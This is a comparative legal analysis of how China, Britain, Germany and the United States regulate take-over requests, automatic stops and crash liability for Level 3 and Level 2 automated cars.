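UN regulations determine whether a maker may sell a car, while national law determines what the person in the driver's seat has to do and who pays or faces prosecution after a crash. China, Britain and Germany all expect a Level 3 car to issue a take-over request, but they differ on whether the user must also act when no request comes. Germany's rules have applied since 2017. Britain passed an Act in 2024 but has not yet brought its main provisions into force. China has a mandatory standard that takes effect in July 2027 and a traffic law that is still a draft.

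### China's route to a mandatory standard

On 16 April 2025, less than three weeks after the Xiaomi crash in Anhui, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in the country's carmakers. It told them to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, to explain the limits of their systems, and to test software properly before sending it to customers' cars. Carmakers had been using labels such as "L2+++" and "quasi-L3", according to National Business Daily's *《道交法修订草案》首次明确“自动驾驶激活状态下违法由车企处理”* (2026). Such labels suggest that the driver is allowed to look away.

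Level 3 cars came onto Chinese roads through a separate pilot scheme that four ministries set up in November 2023. A maker must first get the model approved and may then operate it only in a limited area, with a safety operator in the driver's seat (Han Kun law firm, *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*, 2023).

The two models approved in December 2025 had narrow operating conditions. The news site 环球网 reports that the Arcfox Alpha S could drive itself in a single lane at up to 80 km/h on certain motorways and urban expressways in Beijing. Changan's car in Chongqing was limited to traffic jams and 50 km/h. Drivers could look away from the road, but if they closed their eyes for long, undid the seat belt or left the seat, the car would issue a take-over request. Changan duplicated the car's steering, brakes, power supply and four other functions so a backup could stop the car after a single fault.

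Consumers could not yet buy either model, though they could book a ride in one. China had therefore approved Level 3 cars without releasing them to ordinary drivers. The low speeds also made an automatic stop easier. Braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 62 metres from 80 km/h.

In February 2026, the ministry published a draft standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. According to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026), if the driver did not respond to a take-over request, the car would have to move out of the way of traffic and stop. EVMagz adds that the car would have to switch on its hazard lights and continue its alerts until it reached a safe state. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) says these duties bring a Level 3 car closer to Level 4.

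China's standards authorities approved the final version, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, and the ministry announced it on 4 August in *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The new standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024. From 1 July 2027 it will bind any maker seeking approval for a new Level 3 or Level 4 model, but it does not cover automated parking systems. A draft from June gave already approved models another 13 months, until 1 August 2028, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

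### What GB 44721-2026 requires at Level 3

Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, described its main rules in Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线* (2026). A Level 3 user must remain able to take over and must respond promptly to a request. The car must check that the user is in the driver's seat with the belt fastened. It must also judge the user's ability to drive from at least two indicators, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, and finish each assessment within 30 seconds.

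These checks resemble those in UN Regulation 157 and have the same limitation. A user could be asleep for 30 seconds before the car has to detect it, and at 80 km/h the car would travel about 670 metres in that time.

Sun gave no minimum time between the request and the stop. Press reports have mentioned windows of 10 and 15 seconds. In Regulation 157, 10 seconds is the normal wait after a request, and 15 seconds is the length of the warning to an inattentive user. The June draft referred to that regulation, according to *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation*, a bulletin from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The press may therefore have taken its figures from the UN rules, and this evidence is too weak to treat either figure as a Chinese requirement.

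The standard is more specific about the stop itself. Sun said that a Level 3 car should aim to stop at the side of the road, where it does not obstruct traffic. A Level 4 car is held to a higher requirement and should aim for a safe area away from traffic. Inspectors can check both aims more easily than the UN's "mitigated risk condition". The robotaxis that stopped in the middle lane in Wuhan would have fallen short of both aims.

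Requiring a car to aim for the roadside does not guarantee that it will get there. A car whose rear radar has failed cannot safely cross two lanes to the shoulder, and stopping where it is may be the best option left. Inspectors will need to ask how often a car fails to reach the roadside and why. Otherwise a maker could treat stopping in the lane as its normal solution and reaching the roadside as an ideal.

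A silent failure triggers neither a take-over request nor a safe stop, so the standard's general safety benchmark matters more in such cases. It requires the system to drive at least as safely as a qualified and attentive person. Such a person would see a barrier across the lane, so a system that regularly missed barriers would fail the benchmark even if all its take-over requests worked.

According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, the authorities will check compliance by reviewing the maker's safety management and safety file, and third parties will then test the car in simulation, on a track and on the road. Sun said that the Chinese rules are more detailed than the UN's global regulation and better suited to local traffic. The tests include encounters with electric bicycles.

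China has also issued a separate mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, or combined driver assistance. According to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before GB 44721-2026, and covers the assistance functions, data recording and user training. A maker that relabels a Level 3 system as Level 2 will therefore avoid the Level 3 duties but still face binding rules.

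Some local rules go further on what happens after a stop. Shanghai's measures, in force since 30 October 2026, require operators to get staff to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial English guide. The measures do not cover private Level 3 cars.

### China's draft traffic law and the last second

GB 44721-2026 governs the car. A proposed revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law covers who is responsible for the way it drives. China's legislature first considered the revision on 25 August 2026, and the public could comment until 26 September. It is still a draft.

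Under the draft, if a car breaks a traffic rule while the automated system is driving, the manufacturer or importer is responsible for the violation unless the company proves that the system had nothing to do with it. If the system is off, or the car has only driver assistance, the ordinary rules for human drivers apply.

This would be a major change from the pilot rules, which follow a model from Shenzhen. Luo and Dong explain that under those rules, a driver who is present compensates the victims first and can then try to recover the money from the maker if a defect caused the crash. The driver needs technical evidence to do that, and the maker holds most of it, so a driver who is legally allowed to look away still carries much of the risk of doing so.

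The draft would also require makers to prevent the system from being switched on outside its operating conditions, to train owners, and to disclose those conditions truthfully without contradicting them in advertising. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor quoted in China Youth Daily's *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (2026), expects this to curb exaggerated claims that lead drivers to trust driver assistance too much.

An "active or not" test is weak because a system can switch itself off just before a crash. Suppose the system detects a closed lane one second before impact, issues a take-over request and disengages. At 80 km/h, the car has 22 metres left. A literal reading of the draft might put the blame on a human driver who has been in charge for one second, although the system created the danger.

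National Business Daily raised this problem on the day the legislature took up the draft. Ji Xuehong, who directs a car industry research centre at North China University of Technology, told the newspaper that later regulations must specify what the car records, including whether the system was active, when the driver took over and what the controls were doing. He also wants the records protected against tampering, and a heavier burden of proof on whoever has more of the data. With such records, a court could see that the request had come too late, but it would still need a rule that holds the manufacturer responsible for the seconds after an abrupt handover.

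Yicai's *自动驾驶将正式入法* (2026) quotes another law professor, Zheng Fei, who describes the draft as a framework that leaves the details to such regulations. A rule on late requests would naturally belong in those regulations. The simplest rule would treat the system as active until the user has had a reasonable time to take over.

### Why Britain protects a user who gets no demand

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has a rule of this kind. Its test is whether a car can drive safely and legally when nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs a watchful driver fails, even if it steers well. The Act does not use the SAE levels.

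Some cars that pass will still need a person for part of the journey. While the system is driving, this person is the "user-in-charge", the Act's term for someone in a position to drive but not driving. The system's take-over request, or transition demand, gives the user a set period to take control.

The government can authorise such a car only if users can perceive its demands and have enough time to prepare and then take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally during this period, and if the user has still not taken over by the end, it must deal with the situation safely. The Act does not specify how many seconds the period must last and leaves such details to the authorisation rules.

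During automated driving, the user-in-charge has immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or careless driving. The immunity ends when the user takes control or when the transition period runs out. If the period is ten seconds and the car runs a red light five seconds after the demand to take over, the user has committed no offence. A user who has not taken control after ten seconds is legally a driver again and may be held responsible for what the car does next. The user remains responsible throughout for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts.

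The reasoning comes from the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend legal reforms. In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), they concluded that a car should count as self-driving only if it is safe without anyone monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. They relied on research into the limits of human attention. A law that punished users for missing a hazard would require something most people cannot do reliably. A clear demand to take over avoids this problem because it tells users when their duty begins.

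This led the commissions to reject J3016's rule that the user must react to an evident vehicle failure even without a request. They thought a user should have to respond only to a transition demand. If a tyre bursts, the car must control the situation itself or demand help with enough notice.

The British rule leaves users free to intervene but does not punish them if they don't, even when a failure seems obvious. One can object that if smoke fills the car, most people would want the user to act. But a failure that looks obvious in court may not have been obvious to someone watching a film with headphones on. A duty to react to anything alarming could also lead people to take the wheel from a system that was driving well.

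Under this rule, makers cannot assume that the user will feel a broken suspension part or a flat tyre, so they have to build a car that detects such failures or stays safe despite them. In this respect, Britain requires more of a car with a user-in-charge than J3016 requires of a Level 3 car.

The Act also limits marketing. Ministers can reserve words and symbols for authorised cars, and a business that uses them to promote any other car to consumers commits an offence. A separate offence covers marketing that is likely to mislead people into thinking that an unauthorised car can safely drive itself without monitoring. The second offence is useful because a maker can mislead people without using a reserved word, for example with a video of a driver reading a book.

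The government wanted the scheme to operate from 2026 but has postponed it to late 2027. Until then, the government cannot authorise private cars under the Act, and the Act gives users no immunity.

### What German drivers must notice for themselves

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz) in June 2017 to permit "highly or fully automated" driving with a driver on board. "Highly automated" roughly corresponds to Level 3. Among other things, section 1a requires the car to recognise when the driver needs to take control and to indicate this with "sufficient time in reserve", through a signal that the driver can see, hear, feel or otherwise perceive. The maker must declare in the system description that the car meets the section's requirements.

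German law, like J3016, makes the take-over request part of the definition, but it also uses that definition to decide when drivers may turn their attention away from the traffic. Section 1b allows this only while they use a system that fits section 1a. A driver therefore has no right to look away if the car cannot detect its limits or signal them in time.

Germany's Road Traffic Act does not specify how much time is sufficient, and its 2017 provisions do not require an automatic stop. For the motorway systems on sale so far, both requirements came from UN Regulation 157, because section 1a of the Act also requires the system to comply with international rules or have a European approval. Germany added an automatic stop to the Act in 2021, but only for cars that need no driver.

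Drivers must remain receptive enough to resume control. They must do so without delay if the system requests it, or if they realise, or "obvious circumstances" should make them realise, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. Parliamentary documents give the examples of other motorists honking because of the car's mistakes and the system braking hard for no external reason.

Germany thus places a duty on the driver that Britain's law commissions rejected. The duty gives some protection when the system fails without warning, because a driver who hears several horns may look up in time. But it also makes the right to look away uncertain, since someone reading a book cannot know which circumstances a court will later call obvious. A cautious driver might keep glancing at the road, which would be safer but would remove much of the benefit the buyer paid for.

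The examples also have little to do with crashes like the one in Anhui. If a car drives smoothly towards a barrier, nobody honks and nothing feels wrong until the last moment. The duty helps mainly with failures that develop slowly or that other people notice first.

Section 63a requires the car to record its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system issues a take-over request, or the system develops a technical fault. After a crash, investigators can therefore check whether the system issued a request. To judge whether it should have issued one, they would also need to know what its sensors had detected.

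### No request, and a crash

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself along a motorway at 80 km/h, within its operating conditions. It fails to recognise a closed lane, issues no take-over request and injures a road worker. The user is awake and watching a film.

| Legal position | Who answers for the driving offence? | Who compensates the worker? | How can the cost reach the maker? |
|---|---|---|---|
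| China, pilot rules based on Shenzhen's | No general national rule for automated driving yet | The driver, if the car was at fault | The driver can seek reimbursement for a defect |
| China, draft traffic law and court guidance | The manufacturer or importer, unless it proves that the system was not involved | Depends on the Civil Code and traffic law; compulsory insurance applies | The worker can claim for a defective product |
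| Britain, once the 2024 Act applies | Not the user; the regulator can act against the company responsible for the system | The car's insurer | The insurer can seek reimbursement |
| Germany | The driver, only if there were obvious signs to take over | The car's keeper, regardless of fault, normally through the insurer | The worker or the insurer can claim for a defective product |

British law is the clearest on offences. A user who received no demand to take over has immunity, even if the car had been drifting out of its lane and other drivers had been honking. In Germany, the same signs could make the driver liable. China's draft would hold the maker responsible for the violation, but it does not settle how much a user's failure to notice such signs should count.

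Compensation follows separate rules. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when a car that the government recognises as self-driving causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person does not have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, including the maker.

Under German law, the worker also avoids this technical dispute. The keeper, usually the owner, is liable for harm caused by the operation of the car even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The driver is liable too, unless they can show they were not at fault. A driver who received no take-over request and had no other sign of trouble has a good defence. The limit on liability for deaths and injuries in one accident is €10 million when automated driving caused the harm, twice the normal limit.

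Germany's Road Traffic Act puts strict liability on the keeper, and anyone seeking compensation from the maker has to use product liability law. Luo and Dong describe Germany as having a dual system in which the maker bears more direct liability while the car drives itself, but this is only loosely true. A European Union directive should make claims against makers easier. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt its rules, which treat software as a product and allow courts to order companies to disclose evidence.

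On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance on disputes about artificial intelligence that covers compensation. According to the summary in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, courts apply the Civil Code and the existing traffic law. Victims can claim against the maker or seller if a defect caused the crash, and courts can order companies to hand over complete driving records. If a Level 2 driver's mistake and a defect in the car together cause the harm, the victim can claim against both the driver and the maker or seller. So even if China adopts the draft traffic law, a maker held responsible for the violation will not automatically have to pay the injured worker.

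If the film viewer is also injured, Britain's 2018 Act generally covers them as the insured user, along with everyone else, unless the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was inappropriate. In Germany, strict liability does not protect people involved in operating the vehicle, and the law still regards the user of an automated system as the driver, so an injured user there would probably have to rely on private accident cover or sue the maker.

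If the system had issued a request one second before the impact, the British user would still have immunity as long as they left the controls alone, because the transition period would not have ended. One second would also be too short a period to satisfy the Act. In Germany, such a late request would not leave sufficient time in reserve, and a driver who could not respond within a second would have a strong argument that they were not at fault. China's draft has no equivalent protection yet.

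Insurance helps victims, but it can weaken the pressure on makers to prevent silent failures, in which the car issues no take-over request. In an invented example, a crash costs an insurer €20,000, and proving a software defect would cost €50,000 in expert fees. The insurer will pay the claim and not pursue the maker, even if hundreds of similar crashes have the same cause. Regulators can look for patterns that no single claim reveals. Under China's draft law, they could order a maker to suspend a dangerous automated driving function, and Britain's Act allows the government to suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation. Regulators need reports of silent failures that led to crashes to use these powers well, including crashes that the insurer settled without a dispute.

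## What does United States law require, and what has been proposed?

No federal vehicle safety standard in the United States requires a car to issue a take-over request, or to stop by itself if nobody answers one. California and Nevada have such requirements, but only for cars that can drive without a person watching the road. Neither state's rules apply if the maker tells drivers to supervise the system at all times.

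### What the federal standards cover

Carmakers in the United States do not need government approval before they sell a new model. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, NHTSA writes safety standards, and each maker certifies that its cars meet them. The Act requires the standards to be objective, so that a maker and the agency can run the same test and get the same result.

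Several standards require warnings about parts of the car. Standard 138 requires a car to light a warning lamp within 20 minutes after a tyre has lost a quarter of its recommended pressure. Standard 135 requires a brake warning lamp. Standard 127, which NHTSA adopted in 2024, requires future cars to have a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. These could prevent some crashes after a silent failure, but emergency braking reacts to an obstacle ahead and would not respond to a user who has fallen asleep on a clear road.

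NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a review of 81 standards to find out how they apply to automated vehicles and where manufacturers might struggle to show compliance. The review was not meant to identify missing rules. A Level 3 car has a steering wheel and pedals, so it can meet every standard without a working take-over request, and its manufacturer needs no exemption. A manufacturer that leaves out required equipment does need one, and may then sell only 2,500 such vehicles a year, according to *The On-Ramp*, a newsletter from the law firm Venable.

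### Recalls after something goes wrong

NHTSA has more power once a car is on the road. A maker must recall any car with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the car meets every standard. The agency can therefore treat a missing or late warning as a defect, and is considering doing so for Tesla's warnings in poor visibility. If the maker refuses, NHTSA can order a recall, but may have to prove the defect in court.

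One recall concerned a driving system that shut down abruptly. In October 2021 a test car run by the robotaxi company Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign in California. The system had shut down at most 2.5 seconds earlier, because the software could treat a tiny rounding difference as an error in the car's location, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). After shutting down, it had no safe way to stop the car. Pony.ai corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted this as a sufficient remedy for the three vehicles affected.

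Recalls can also cover Level 2 systems. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add alerts that urge drivers using Autopilot to keep watching the road. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was good enough, because drivers had crashed after receiving it. In September 2026 the agency began investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners add to their cars. The investigation followed five crashes into stopped vehicles, which killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

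When NHTSA relies on recalls, it usually acts only after people have been hurt, and each recall binds only one maker. A standard would set in advance what every maker's warnings have to achieve.

Investigators also lack data. NTSB (2026) lists the lack of federal data-recording requirements among the safety issues in its two investigations of crashes of Fords being driven hands-free. Federal rules have required the recorders that most cars carry to store only the last five seconds before a crash, at two readings a second. A rule from December 2024 raises this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, but NHTSA delayed it in May 2026 after carmakers objected. A quarter of the vehicles covered must now comply from September 2028, and all but some small makers' vehicles by September 2031.

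A ten-second take-over request followed by an automatic stop from 130 km/h takes about 19 seconds. If the car hits something at the end of that sequence, a record of the last five seconds begins after the user has failed to respond. A 20-second record would cover the whole sequence, although the recorder would not have to log the request itself.

NHTSA has few people working on automated driving. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, Smith (2026) told senators that the whole agency has about as many staff as one Amazon warehouse, and that its automated driving team is smaller than the staff of a single McDonald's. He said the government's staff cuts had affected that team especially badly.

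### California and Nevada

California's first law on automated vehicles, passed in 2012, included a duty close to the one in dispute. The manufacturer must certify that the car alerts the operator when it detects a failure of the autonomous technology. The system must then require the operator to take control or, if the operator does not or cannot, be able to bring the car to a complete stop.

The statute leaves several questions open. The word "either" suggests that a maker may choose between a handover and a stop, but the statute describes the stop as what happens when the handover fails, which suggests that the car needs both. The duty begins only when the system detects a failure, so it may not cover fog or a closed lane that a fault-free system cannot handle. The law sets no minimum notice for a handover, and stopping in the fast lane would count as a complete stop.

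New regulations from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, in force since 28 April 2026, fill some of these gaps. According to the California State Assembly, makers must describe how the system reaches a minimal-risk condition and how a car without a driver makes a controlled stop if the system cannot reach that condition. To get a permit, a maker must submit a safety case. For a car or light van, it must also complete 50,000 miles of testing with a driver before it can test without one or deploy the vehicle.

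The DMV does not set a pass mark for the stop, but it can now limit the size of a company's fleet or restrict it to certain roads, hours or weather conditions. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

The new reporting duties fit Level 3 less well. Companies must report when a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it, including how long it stood there and whether it blocked an ambulance. They must also report when a test driver takes over after a system failure. If a customer's Level 3 car stops in the middle lane because the customer is asleep, the stop seems to fall outside both categories, since the car is not driverless and the customer is not a test driver. The gap is small for now because only one company has a permit to deploy a Level 3 car.

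Nevada's 2012 regulations were worded almost the same as California's statute, but they required a car whose operator could not take over to move out of traffic before stopping. In 2017 the state rewrote its law using the terms of J3016. A fully autonomous vehicle must now be able to reach a minimal-risk condition if its driving system fails.

All these rules apply to systems that can drive without a person's active control or monitoring, so they exclude Level 2 systems, which the driver is supposed to monitor. Koopman calls this the "Level 2 loophole". A car that stops at lights, turns at junctions and completes whole journeys can look just like a robotaxi under test, but its maker can avoid the permit system by saying that the driver remains responsible. Since 2023, California has forbidden makers to use names or advertising that would lead a reasonable person to think that a partly automated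 car drives itself.

### Were Tesla's customers testing a Level 4 car?

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman tried to close the loophole using existing rules. Their 2021 JURIST essay, *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?*, concerns the "beta" version of Full Self-Driving, which about 2,000 selected customers were using at the time.

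Widen and Koopman start from J3016's principle that a feature's level depends on the maker's design intent. The 2021 edition adds that a Level 4 feature remains Level 4 during testing, even if a test driver has to supervise it. Tesla's website said the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Widen and Koopman conclude that Tesla was testing a Level 4 feature, or at least a Level 3 one.

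California lets only a manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees test autonomous vehicles, and designees drive the manufacturer's car, not their own. The essay argues that Tesla's customers were not testers because they drove their own cars, so Tesla had deployed an autonomous vehicle without the required permit. It urges the DMV to make Tesla explain why the state should not seek an injunction. If the DMV had agreed, Tesla would also have had to meet the 2012 requirement to alert the driver and then hand over control or stop the car.

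Tesla had told the DMV that the final release would be Level 2. The essay argues that this statement describes a future product, and that the letters don't make clear what level the beta was. It also points out that if Tesla had denied any intent to build a self-driving car, the name "Full Self-Driving" would have been misleading.

Bryant Walker Smith raises a better objection in a 2021 piece for Stanford CIS. He distinguishes the level of automation a developer hopes to reach from the level it assumes the system has today. A prototype with a watchful driver behaves like ordinary driver assistance, which works "unless and until" it fails. He also notes that California's regulations referred to an older edition of J3016, which lacked the sentence about test vehicles that the essay relies on.

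The essay is right that a maker should not be able to choose its regulator by choosing a label. But a test based on intent is easy to avoid, because a maker can simply not disclose its plans. The argument is also weaker now that Tesla describes the system as "Supervised" and has it in more than three million vehicles, since it is hard to call that many drivers a selected group of testers. Koopman has more recently suggested regulating by what the car can do, and bringing advanced Level 2 systems under their own rules whatever the maker calls them.

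### Criminal liability around a take-over request

*Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, by the same two writers, appeared in JURIST as Mercedes-Benz prepared to sell Drive Pilot in Nevada and California. It proposes that state legislatures settle who can face prosecution at each stage of a handover.

The maker tells users in the owner's manual that they may watch a film until the car issues a take-over request. But that statement does not bind a criminal court, which could still treat the user as the driver if the car ran someone over. American prosecutors have already charged people in the driver's seat after fatal crashes with automation engaged, including Uber's operator in Tempe.

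The law would have to specify whether the user becomes responsible as soon as the car issues a take-over request or only when a grace period ends. Widen and Koopman mention the ten-second period in UN Regulation 157, which no American state had adopted. They also ask what happens if the car hands over control in a position from which nobody could recover, and whether the maker should be responsible when the user is not, for example when a car runs a red light and kills someone without having issued a request.

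A fixed period makes the legal position clear to buyers, but users should not automatically become criminally responsible when it ends. About 1 per cent of older people who are reading may need more than ten seconds just to begin steering or braking. Making them criminally responsible in the eleventh second would punish some people for being slow at something they had no chance to practise. Legislators could protect the user fully during the grace period, as Britain's Act already does, and afterwards ask whether a reasonable person would have taken control by then.

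Koopman and Widen's *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* proposes that, for compensation, the law treat the software as a "Computer Driver". A jury would ask whether the software drove at least as carefully as an attentive, unimpaired person would have. The paper also sets out how to judge the human's share of the fault when control passes from the computer to the person.

The proposal would help most when a system fails without issuing a take-over request. Suppose such a failure lets a Level 3 car drive into a lane clearly marked as closed with cones, where it injures a worker. Under ordinary product liability, the worker has to show that the software was defective, which probably requires expensive experts. The proposal would require the worker to show only that an attentive driver would have seen the cones.

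### Blaming the driver at Level 2

At Level 2 the law usually starts from the driver's duty to watch. *Driving Uncertainty*, an article on makers' liability for assisted driving, considers product liability claims unpromising for people injured by such cars, because claimants generally have to prove a defect. Burke Robertson is more optimistic and expects the maker to bear the main liability when drivers trust the system too much and cannot retake control in time, perhaps with a reduction for the driver's own fault.

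No federal rule currently requires driver monitoring or requires a car to respond when the driver stops paying attention. When someone blames a Level 2 crash on inattention, Koopman would check whether the car's monitoring detected it and, if so, whether the car responded, for example by slowing down and then making a safe stop if the driver still did not respond. He also says that a sudden swerve or burst of acceleration that no ordinary driver could correct should count as a design defect.

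A legislature could turn his questions into a presumption that a crash caused by inattention resulted from a defect, unless the maker proves otherwise. Makers hold the camera records, so they are better placed than a victim to show what happened. Europe's new product liability rules go part of the way. They let a court presume a defect where technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove, according to TNW's *Toyota's FSD-like system arrives in 2028, but the driver stays liable*.

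One objection is that a presumption would excuse careless drivers. Someone who defeats the camera with a photograph and then goes to sleep should not be able to recover all their losses from the maker. The maker could rebut the presumption by showing that its monitoring was hard to fool, and courts could still reduce what the driver recovers. A presumption would also be costly for makers of simple lane-keeping systems, which may have no camera facing the driver, so it would suit advanced systems better than basic ones.

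### Federal proposals in 2026

| Measure | Status | Bearing on requests and stops |
|---|---|---|
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Established in June 2026; needs American rulemaking to have effect | Contains duties on both |
| Brake standard for cars without manual controls | Proposed on 26 June 2026 | None for Level 3 cars |
| AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme | Withdrawn on 26 June 2026 | Would have given NHTSA more data |
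| SELF DRIVE Act | Still in a House committee in June 2026 | Safety case for automated vehicles |
| BUILD 250 Act | Approved by a House committee, 62 to 2, on 21 May 2026 | Safety case for automated lorries and buses |
| Stay in Your Lane Act | Introduced in the Senate in December 2025 | Emphasises operating limits |

The global regulation is the only measure that would introduce into American law a general duty to request a take-over and stop. In January 2026 NHTSA asked the public whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with American standards and how it might affect innovation. To give the regulation legal force in the United States, NHTSA would have to propose a rule, take comments and justify the final rule.

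The agency's own proposals concern vehicles that people cannot drive. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the June proposal would drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles without manual controls. Such a vehicle would still have to stop within the same distance as any other, measured from when its driving system sends the command to brake. The test therefore excludes the time the system takes to recognise that it should stop. At 100 km/h, the vehicle travels 28 metres in each second of that time. In March, NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposed dropping the gear display requirement for the same kind of vehicle.

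In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a programme that would have offered companies exemptions in return for reporting and independent assessment. Industry groups said the paperwork would outweigh the benefits, while the National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the programme to be compulsory. NHTSA withdrew the proposal because it expected few companies to join.

The SELF DRIVE Act, the most far-reaching of the bills in Congress, would require makers of automated vehicles to produce a safety case and would limit what states may regulate. Venable reports that Representative Bob Latta offered it in May as an amendment to a wider vehicle bill, and that committee members supported the idea but wanted more work on the text. An adequate safety case for a Level 3 car would have to cover handovers, but that is weaker than an explicit requirement. The law firm Greenberg Traurig contrasts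 the bill with the Stay in Your Lane Act, which puts operating limits ahead of rapid deployment. Any bill not enacted by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

A 2021 infrastructure law required the Department of Transportation to study driver monitoring systems that reduce distraction and automation complacency, and to consider making rules, but no standard has followed. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board was still recommending monitoring requirements.

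### Smith's warning about overriding the states

Bryant Walker Smith's answers to the Senate focus on the limits such a bill would place on states. He calls these limits premature at best, because states can order unsafe vehicles off the road and their juries can punish manufacturers when federal standards fall behind. He lists a dozen questions the SELF DRIVE Act leaves unanswered, such as whether a state could demand an updated safety case when a car is ten years old.

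He proposes judging companies by their trustworthiness, since direct proof of safety takes millions of miles of driving. A trustworthy company explains what it is doing and why it considers that reasonably safe, and supports this with data that others can verify. The robotaxi company Cruise failed such a test in 2023, when it showed regulators a video of a crash without mentioning that its car had then dragged the victim about 20 feet. However, trust is difficult to write into a standard, and a candid company can still build a poor take-over request.

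Smith also explains two Supreme Court decisions relevant to a rule on handovers. Federal law provides that meeting a standard does not protect a maker from lawsuits, but the court blocked a claim over a missing airbag because the standard had let makers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. It later allowed a claim over a missing shoulder belt, although that standard had also offered a choice. If NHTSA let makers choose between a take-over request and an automatic stop, someone hit by a car without the stop might be unable to sue over its absence. Congress or NHTSA could reduce that risk by stating that the choice sets only a minimum requirement.

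### Industry's case for existing law

Carmakers do not argue that warnings are unnecessary. Their main trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), supported the global regulation but told NHTSA that parts of it could not become American standards. It says nobody has defined how to measure a "competent and careful human driver", and that no car can meet an absolute requirement not to cause collisions. It also objects to rules on a carmaker's internal processes, and would prefer regulators to set the safety goal and let carmakers decide how to reach it.

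Under the group's own principles for Level 2 monitoring, if a driver ignores escalating warnings, the car should take corrective action, "such as disengaging the Level 2 system", leaving a larger gap to the car ahead or coming to a safe stop. A maker could therefore follow the principles by disengaging the system, which would leave a moving car with nobody steering it if the driver were unconscious.

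The Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) argues that special liability rules are premature and unnecessary for safe operation. The think tank was opposing bills that would have assigned liability for both defects and negligent driving by automated vehicles.

Existing law can make a manufacturer pay large damages after a crash. After the 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot ran a stop sign, a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the blame and awarded damages that included $200 million in punitive damages. A judge upheld the total of $243 million in February 2026. But the case took more than six years. Smith notes that the victims could sue only because they were not Tesla customers, whose contracts would have sent them to private arbitration. Tesla also said for years that it did not have key data, until an independent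 expert recovered them from the car. Liability that depends on so much persistence and luck gives manufacturers a weak reason to improve a warning before anyone is hurt.

A standard on handovers could meet the fair demand for objective rules. NHTSA could have a car drive itself around a test track at 100 km/h, trigger a take-over request and leave the controls untouched. It could measure when each warning starts, how long the system keeps control, how hard it brakes and where it stops, then repeat the test with a blocked lane, a covered sensor and a dummy slumped in the driver's seat. UN Regulation 157 already contains limits that would suit such tests. Track tests cannot measure how often the system misses a closed lane on real roads, so the agency would also need records from customers' cars, including trips on which a failure to warn did no harm.
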